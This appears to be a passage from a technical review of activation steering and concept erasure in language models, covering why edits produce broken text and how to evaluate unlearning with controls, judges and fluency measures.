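A follow-up to the weekday experiments suggests that the shape of the natural region may not be the best guide to natural output. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) trained a network to place activations close together when they lead to similar outputs, then steered along the shortest paths in that space. The outputs were more natural than those of the earlier methods on weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but less natural on letters and ages. Where the method worked, the useful information included how the later layers respond as well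 as where natural activations lie. Oozeer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists.

### Moving steered activations back

Another way to test for a causal role is to make a steered activation more natural and see whether the text improves. Luo and colleagues did this in February 2026 with their generative models, which are diffusion models. Training mixes a natural activation z with random noise e in varying proportions,

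z_t = (1 − t)z + te

and teaches a network to recover the direction from z to e. To correct a steered activation, they mix it with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5) and let the network remove the noise in 20 steps. The network has learned only from natural activations, so it tends to restore something more typical while keeping much of the original content.

The procedure does little damage by itself. Using it to replace natural activations in the 8-billion-parameter model raised prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when the activations were rebuilt with a sparse autoencoder.

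Luo and colleagues then steered Llama models towards positive sentiment, particular personas and 500 randomly chosen autoencoder features. A language model or a specialized classifier judged how well the text expressed the concept, and they scored fluency separately. In each setting, corrected steering expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. When they steered towards one persona, for example, the text from a push of strength 3 with correction was as fluent as the text from a push of strength 2 without it. Both texts scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, so the correction improved the trade-off but did not restore normal text.

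The benefit was greatest when the push was at least as large as a typical activation. Directional ablation and LEACE usually make much smaller changes, so they may benefit less.

The strongest part of this evidence is a comparison of generative models of different quality. For the smaller Llama model, generative models trained with more computing power fitted natural activations better and improved steering more, as one would expect if unnatural activations were causing the harm. But a better generative model also preserves more of the original activation, which could improve the text by itself. The correction changes both how far the activation moves and where it ends up, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

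Applying the same correction after erasure could bring the concept back. In the two-cluster example, the network would tend to move an activation at 0 towards −3 or +3, because natural activations lie there. If the rest of the activation still contained information about the class, such as a profession associated with one gender, the network could use it to move the activation back to its original cluster.

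Xu and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They used their assumption about unreliable decoding to derive a formula for how coherence should fall as the push grows, and the formula fitted their results closely. But they did not measure the distance from natural activations in that analysis, and any cause of damage that grows with the push could produce a similar curve. Their measure of coherence also depends on the total probability of two prepared answers, one expressing the concept and one opposing it, so it would fall if the model gave more probability to a different but equally coherent answer.

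### Entangled concepts

An edit can have side effects without producing an unnatural activation if the target concept shares a direction with other concepts. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how common such effects are. They defined 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and refusal, and steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards each behaviour that steering could reliably change. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

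Depending on the model, 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points. If the random directions moved the activations equally far, the distance moved cannot explain the difference. However, the study did not measure how far the activations were from natural ones.

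A single contrast between long, detailed answers and short ones accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in side effects. But the cosine similarity between two steering directions predicted their effects on each other poorly, explaining at most 19 per cent of the variation. Some pairs of directions affected each other with opposite signs. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

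Ong and colleagues partly predicted these effects without steering the model. Using only ordinary answers, they fitted a linear map from the steered layer to a later one and trained probes for the behaviours there. For the largest predicted effects, this gave the correct sign in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent from always guessing the more common sign. Since the method learned only from natural activations, its success suggests that some side effects arise from the model's ordinary processing. But the predictions' rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between repeated measurements.

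Entanglement is a good explanation for unwanted changes in behaviour, but this study does not test whether it causes broken text, because Ong and colleagues kept each push below the strength at which the text degenerated. In linear erasure, entanglement would mean that removing the concept also removes something the model needs for another task, as when erasing gender weakens a profession classifier.

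### Directions to which the model is unusually sensitive

Later layers may respond gently to a push in one direction and violently to a push of the same length in another. Suppose that a push (a, b) changes the output by

½(100a² + b²)

A push of (0.2, 1) then changes it by 2.5. The first entry accounts for less than 4 per cent of the push's squared length but 80 per cent of the effect. Removing that entry would leave the length almost unchanged and cut the effect to 0.5.

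In October 2026, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues reported something similar in real models in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They chose a token that would begin an answer with the intended behaviour and measured how the loss on that token curves as the steering vector changes. They used 12 prompts to estimate the 15 directions with the greatest curvature, called sharp directions, and subtracted the steering vector's component along them. That component held 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length.

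This small correction improved steering in all 25 conditions tested, across three tasks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one layer of Mistral-7B, it raised the score for positive sentiment from 0.67 to 0.97. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the difference between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. The correction shortened the vector by less than 3 per cent, which is too little to plausibly explain these results.

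Most of these scores measure whether steering produced the intended behaviour, not whether the text was fluent. In one task, however, 70 to 100 per cent of the answers were incoherent when Azizi and colleagues steered strongly along only the sharp directions.

They also found that the sharp directions hardly overlap with those in which natural activations vary most. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, about the same as for two random subspaces. This shows that sensitivity does not simply reflect high variance, but it does not rule out unnatural activations as the cause of the damage. Suppose natural activations in the example above have a standard deviation of 0.02 in the first entry and 1 in the second. The push (0.2, 1) then has a Mahalanobis length of about 10, and removing the first entry reduces this to 1. Removing that entry would therefore make the push both less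 disruptive and much more natural. Separating the explanations would require knowing how much natural activations vary along the sharp directions.

Later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than others, but that alone is no reason to prefer another affine edit to LEACE. LEACE is the smallest affine edit that linearly erases the concept under any fixed weighting of directions, including weighting by curvature. If the later layers' sensitivity to each direction were the same at every activation, LEACE would therefore minimize the average effect of this kind. In practice their sensitivity varies between inputs, so an edit that adapts to each activation could do less harm.

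### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary only how far the edited activations end up from natural ones, while removing the same amount of the concept and moving each activation the same distance. None of the experiments above does this. AmbCE++, the closest comparison for erasure, changed both the direction and the distance each activation moved.

In one version of the experiment, researchers could apply LEACE to every activation, then add a second shift of fixed length, perpendicular to LEACE's shift. This second shift would move activations towards the nearest natural activations in some runs and away from them in others. Because the shifts are perpendicular and the second always has the same length, each activation would move the same total distance in every run.

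The second shift should depend only on the erased activation, so that it cannot add information about the concept. It could still make nonlinear traces of the concept easier to detect, so researchers would need to train new probes after each edit and compare only edits with equal leakage. They would also need to check that the edits preserve unrelated information equally well. Otherwise, entanglement could explain a difference in the text.

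To test sensitivity at the same time, researchers could choose some shifts with a small estimated effect on the later layers and others with a large one. Each edited model would write text on the same prompts, and judges would score the text without knowing which edit the model had received. The table shows how often broken text should appear under two of the explanations.

| Second shift | If distance causes the damage | If sensitivity causes it |
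|---|---|---|
| Towards natural activations, low sensitivity | Rarely | Rarely |
| Towards natural activations, high sensitivity | Rarely | Often |
| Away from natural activations, low sensitivity | Often | Rarely |
| Away from natural activations, high sensitivity | Often | Often |

If entanglement were the main cause, the amount of broken text should instead increase with the loss of unrelated information, and the four groups should produce similar amounts of broken text when that loss is matched.

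Examples for the third row, large and unnatural shifts with low sensitivity, may be hard to find. Training shapes the later layers' responses only where natural activations occur, so their responses may be erratic almost everywhere else. If researchers found few such shifts, distance and sensitivity would be parts of the same explanation, in which unnatural activations cause damage through high sensitivity.

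## How to test for broken text as well as removal

A reasonable standard for successfully erasing a body of facts is that the model then answers questions about them as fluently, and as wrongly, as a similar model that never learned them. Testing this requires checking both whether each answer reveals the erased facts and whether it is coherent. Common tests check only one of these, or check coherence on unrelated prompts, so a broken model can pass. Most of the studies below tested models edited by retraining or steering, but their tests apply equally to linear erasure.

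### Multiple-choice scores

As with RMU, a chance-level score can come from a broken model instead of one that only lacks the erased knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues produced a more extreme example when they trained ELM without the term that protects other text. The resulting Zephyr-7B model scored 24.3 per cent on the hazardous biology questions, the lowest of any variant in that comparison, so it would rank as the most successful on the erased subject alone. But its MMLU score fell from 58.5 to 23.6 per cent, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.3 to 1.2.

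A score far below chance is also a warning sign. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, notes that a model can reach zero accuracy by writing irrelevant characters or refusing to answer. It therefore also reports the model's accuracy before training on the material to be forgotten.

The result can also depend on whether researchers take the model's answer to be the most probable option letter or the option with the most probable full text. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), brief retraining appeared to restore the original model's accuracy under the letter rule but not under the text rule, so the choice of rule could change the conclusion drawn from a relearning test.

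A looser rule accepts a written answer if the correct letter appears anywhere in it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested this rule on questions about images. When the prompt did not list the options, a model that had not been trained on the questions scored 0.87 when graded against the correct letters and 0.84 when graded against wrong ones, presumably because a letter such as A appears in almost any sentence. Even with the options listed, the rule gave one damaged model an accuracy of 0.90 instead of 0.67 on the material it was meant to forget, because its answers listed several letters. This damage made the removal look worse than it was, though damage that stopped a model from writing any letters would make the removal look better.

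*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes yes-or-no questions instead, on the reasoning that a model without the knowledge should be highly uncertain or say that it does not know. It rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1 and computes their entropy,

H = −p(yes) ln p(yes) − p(no) ln p(no)

which is highest, at 0.69, when the two are equally likely. But a broken model can reach this maximum too. If it gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 2 per cent each and the other 96 per cent to stray symbols, rescaling turns this into an even split. Researchers should therefore also report the total probability of the two words before rescaling.

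### General benchmarks

Most benchmark questions have nothing to do with the erased subject, so damage limited to that subject hardly changes the average score. If one question in 1,000 concerns it, failing all such questions lowers the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. After RMU, for instance, Zephyr-7B produced gibberish on hazardous subjects, but its MMLU and MT-Bench scores barely changed. The general tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to score coherence have the same weakness. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, add that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU cannot detect changes in how a model writes.

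Damage can be worst just outside the erased subject. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, 2026) retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch, and tested it on facts it should have kept. With RMU and an older training set, accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 86 to 84 per cent, and the average over all the retained questions fell from 51.1 to 46.9. But accuracy on other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44 per cent to zero. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the model wrote "Answer" over and over.

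### Perplexity

Perplexity favours repetitive text, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose an erased model writes 200 tokens by repeating the same 20 tokens ten times. The model that measures perplexity gives each token a probability of 1/20 on the first pass and 0.99 after that. The perplexity is then

exp[(20 ln 20 + 180 × 0.01) / 200] ≈ 1.36

Fluent text might have a perplexity of 6, so the loop's lower score makes it look much better. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for looping text in real output.

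Something similar may have happened when Gandikota and colleagues applied RMU to the base version of Llama3-8B. The model's MMLU score fell from 62.1 to 40.1 and its MT-Bench score from 5.6 to 3.9. Yet the reverse perplexity of its text about hazardous subjects improved from 9.1 to 4.1. The text may have been repetitive or merely formulaic, and perplexity cannot distinguish the two.

A quick check for repetition is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Macocco and colleagues found that it correlated with judges' fluency scores more strongly than perplexity did. In the example above, if each token is a word, the loop scores 20/200 = 0.1. But a string of random words scores close to 1, so the ratio cannot replace perplexity.

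*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines both ideas in one score by dividing the square of the share of distinct word pairs by the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The loop scores about 0.03, random words with no repeated pairs and a perplexity of 1,000 score 0.14, and fluent text with 95 per cent distinct pairs and a perplexity of 6 scores 0.50. The score correctly ranks fluent text highest, but researchers should still report its two parts separately, because loops and random words are different faults and may have different causes.

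### Judges that see only removal

Many studies use another language model to judge the answers. If the judge checks only whether an answer reveals the erased fact, it will pass gibberish. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, report that two standard safety judges scored the same degenerate text in opposite directions, so the choice of judge alone could create an apparent effect.

Judges therefore need separate instructions for removal and quality. In *BLADE* (2026), the judge scores each answer about retained knowledge from 0 to 2 for accuracy and from 0 to 2 for quality, where gibberish, garbled tokens or loops get 0. *ReLearn* (2025) uses five-point scales for forgetting, relevance and fluency. Gibberish can get full marks for forgetting, because that scale only requires the answer to avoid the sensitive knowledge, but it should score low on fluency. The relevance scale is less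 suited to erased subjects, because its top mark requires a comprehensive and precise response, which a model without the knowledge cannot give.

The categories can also be too broad. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) divides answers into correct recall, plausible but incorrect content, and a third category for answers that are fabricated, unrelated or incoherent. These categories suit a study of leaked knowledge, but a test for broken text should count fluent inventions separately from strings of random symbols.

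### Scoring both on the same answer

In a hypothetical example, two erasers each reduce a model's accuracy to chance on 200 four-option questions. The researchers then ask the same questions without options and count the broken answers.

| | Eraser A | Eraser B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 25% | 25% |
| Broken answers | 120 (60%) | 4 (2%) |
| Both ignorant and coherent, at most | 80 (40%) | 196 (98%) |

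The erasers do equally well on the multiple-choice test, although B may produce more than twice as many acceptable answers. The figures in the last row are upper limits because some coherent answers may still reveal the facts. If ten of them do in each model, the shares fall to 35 and 93 per cent.

If a share b of the answers is broken and a share r reveals the facts, the share that is coherent and does not reveal the facts lies between 1 − b − r and the smaller of 1 − b and 1 − r. Finding the exact share requires scoring each answer for both properties.

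Averaging the removal and coherence scores can hide the problem completely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine specificity and coherence with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Suppose researchers combined removal and coherence this way, and half of a model's answers revealed the facts in good prose while the other half were gibberish. Both scores would be 50 per cent, and so would their harmonic mean, even though every coherent answer revealed the facts.

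### Random and equal-sized controls

A control edit separates the effect of removing the concept from the effect of disturbing the model at all. Jalal-Kamali's experiment with clarifying questions used each half of the data as the test set once.

| Test half | Clarifying questions, no edit | Fitted direction ablated | Random direction ablated | Texts changed by the random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
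| First | 21 of 50 | 9 | 19 | 42 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 | 23 | 44 of 50 |

Ablating the fitted direction changed 14 answers in the first half from clarifying questions to other responses, and changed 2 the other way. In the second half, it changed 18 from clarifying questions to other responses and none the other way. The random ablation changed the category of only 4 answers in the first half and none in the second, so the loss of clarifying questions was specific to the fitted direction.

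The changes counted in the last column don't necessarily mean the text was damaged. Because the model always chose its most probable next token, a tiny disturbance can change its choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and everything after that point may then differ. Most of the 86 changed texts could still be good. The categories only describe what kind of answer the model gave, so a test for broken text should also score the quality of answers under each edit.

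The random ablation was also a much smaller edit than many erasures, since it moved a typical activation by only about a ninetieth of its length. If an activation's component along the concept direction is a tenth of its length, erasing that component moves it nine times as far. A fairer control subtracts the same amount along a random unit vector w:

x′ = x − (u·x)w

This control moves the activation exactly as far as directional ablation does but leaves the component along u almost unchanged, because w is nearly perpendicular to u. If the real edit runs at every layer, the control should move the activation at each layer by the average distance recorded there during the real edit. Otherwise the formula would subtract the full amount again at every layer, because the control never removes the component along u.

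Natural activations may vary less along a random direction than along the concept direition, which would make a shift of the same size more unusual. Another useful comparison would be to erase an unrelated concept whose direction has a similar spread of activations. Researchers also need more than one random direction. With 19 of them, the concept direction would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect if it were no different from the rest.

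### A protocol

These studies suggest the following procedure for testing an eraser.

1. Choose the eraser's settings on a separate set of questions, and fix the standard for success before seeing the results.
2. Train several kinds of new probe on the edited activations, linear and nonlinear, and report the most accurate. Check that each kind can find the concept before the edit, so that a failure to learn does not pass for erasure.
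3. Ask free questions about the concept in several forms. Peleg and colleagues use direct questions that name the subject, reverse questions that give the fact and ask for the subject, and indirect questions that reach the fact through other clues. Each has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no wording reveals it.
4. Judge removal and coherence separately for each of these answers. Judge coherence and accuracy on close subjects and on unrelated prompts, and report each group on its own.
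5. Count loops, repeated phrases and unnatural evasions, such as abrupt changes of subject or warnings that only the erased concept triggers. Include conversations of several turns.
6. On unrelated prompts, compare the edited model's answers with the unedited model's.
7. Measure how far the edited activations lie from natural ones, using natural activations that played no part in fitting the eraser.
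8. Repeat the coherence tests with random and equal-sized control edits.
9. Have people score a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and compare their scores with the judge's.

The type of free-form question can completely change the result. Peleg and colleagues tested a model that had been retrained with RMU on the older data. Direct questions elicited only 4 per cent of the Challenger facts, direct and indirect questions together elicited 80 per cent, and reverse questions elicited all of them. Using only direct questions would have made the removal look almost complete.

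A grammar check is not enough to count evasions. When Gandikota and colleagues asked an ELM model which pathogen forms abscesses and can return after treatment, it wrote a first-person complaint about having herpes and then moved on to Debtors Anonymous. The sentences are readable, so a fluency score could miss how odd the answer is. Researchers also cannot list every odd behavior in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that searches two models' answers for systematic differences and describes them in words. In one comparison involving unlearning, one of the models often left answers incomplete or asked users to supply the missing words.

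Repetition can build up over a conversation. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion. They chose settings that kept coherence in single answers at 90 per cent or more of its normal level, but coherence still declined over ten turns when they applied the same steering to every token. To measure repetition, they counted a sentence as reused if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any sentence from an earlier turn. They also measured how many four-word sequences had appeared before. Both measures rise in any long conversation, so they reported them for the unedited model too.

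Comparisons with the unedited model's answers also need a baseline, because the same model can answer one prompt in many ways. Researchers should sample the unedited model twice on the same prompt and measure how similar the two answers are. Herbster and colleagues compared steered and unsteered answers by the similarity of their embeddings. They also measured the probability that the unsteered model assigned to the steered text, though repetitive loops can score well on that measure for the same reason that they have low perplexity.

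Human checks matter most when broken text is rare. Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 answers themselves and compared the results with their judge's. Agreement, measured by linear kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.62 for fluency and 0.86 for toxicity removal, the latter on a sample of 200. On 30 shared examples, the researchers agreed with one another at 0.82 on average across their measures. In the toxicity task, the judge's safety guardrails often stopped it from scoring how well answers followed instructions, so studies of hazardous subjects should report how many scores are missing.

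Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of broken answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. For eraser A in the invented example, the measured rate of broken text would be 56 per cent instead of 60. For eraser B it would be 6.7 per cent instead of 2, and almost three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. People should therefore check both flagged and unflagged answers. Detecting small differences also takes many answers. An 80 per cent chance of telling a 2 per cent rate of broken text from a 4 per cent rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, requires about 1,100 answers from each model.

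### What an ignorant answer looks like

Coherence is easier to define than natural ignorance. Gandikota and colleagues describe the ideal as a model that never encountered the concept in training, yet they train ELM to call the concept harmful and suggest another subject. A model trained without any text about a virus would have no basis for calling it dangerous. Asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, a model trained without any text about Harry Potter might reply that it does not recognize the name, ask which book he is from, or guess. Without chat training, it would probably invent an answer. All of these responses would be natural, but a stock phrase repeated for every question would not. The judge in *CUSE* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, gives "templated" answers at most 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

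Peleg and colleagues prefer a polite refusal to a guess because a model trained only to avoid the correct answer may write something worse. One of the models they tested answered a question about a real singer with invented allegations. Preferring refusals is sensible for a released product, but a refusal is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

A model that always refuses can even do better on strict tests than one that doesn't know the fact, because it would score a perfect zero. If an ignorant model has a 2 per cent chance of guessing the fact from each of 45 wordings of a question, and the guesses are independent, it will state the fact at least once about 60 per cent of the time. Answers to reverse questions are even easier to guess, since only a few space shuttles ever flew.

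A model trained without text on the subject would provide a baseline for erasure. If it scored 35 per cent on the multiple-choice questions by guessing from their wording, the target for the erased model would also be 35 per cent, and a score of 25 per cent would suggest either damage or avoidance. The baseline model's free answers would show how often to expect guesses, statements of not knowing and requests for context when a model lacks the knowledge.

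A model retrained without the material can also reveal a faulty test. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* first checks that the original model scores higher than the retrained one, because otherwise there is nothing to forget. The original model led by 0.18 on two sets of questions. When the researchers left the options out of the prompts and used the loose letter rule, the lead fell to 0.04 on one set and disappeared on the other. Without the retrained model, they might have mistaken the scoring fault for a property of the models.

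For real subjects, training such a reference model takes far more compute than erasing a concept from an existing one, and references to Harry Potter are so scattered across the web that no filter would catch them all. Two training runs also differ by chance, so one reference model may not be enough. Using invented facts, as in the relearning test proposed earlier, avoids most of these problems, but knowledge added in a short round of training may be easier to erase than knowledge acquired throughout training.

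An easier substitute is to ask the unedited model about a made-up series of novels. Researchers could write the questions in the style of the Harry Potter questions and record the model's answers. They would then mask the names and ask judges to tell these answers from the erased model's answers about Harry Potter. If the judges did no better than chance, the erased model's answers would look like normal responses to an unfamiliar subject, though the model might still contain knowledge that only probes or retraining could detect.
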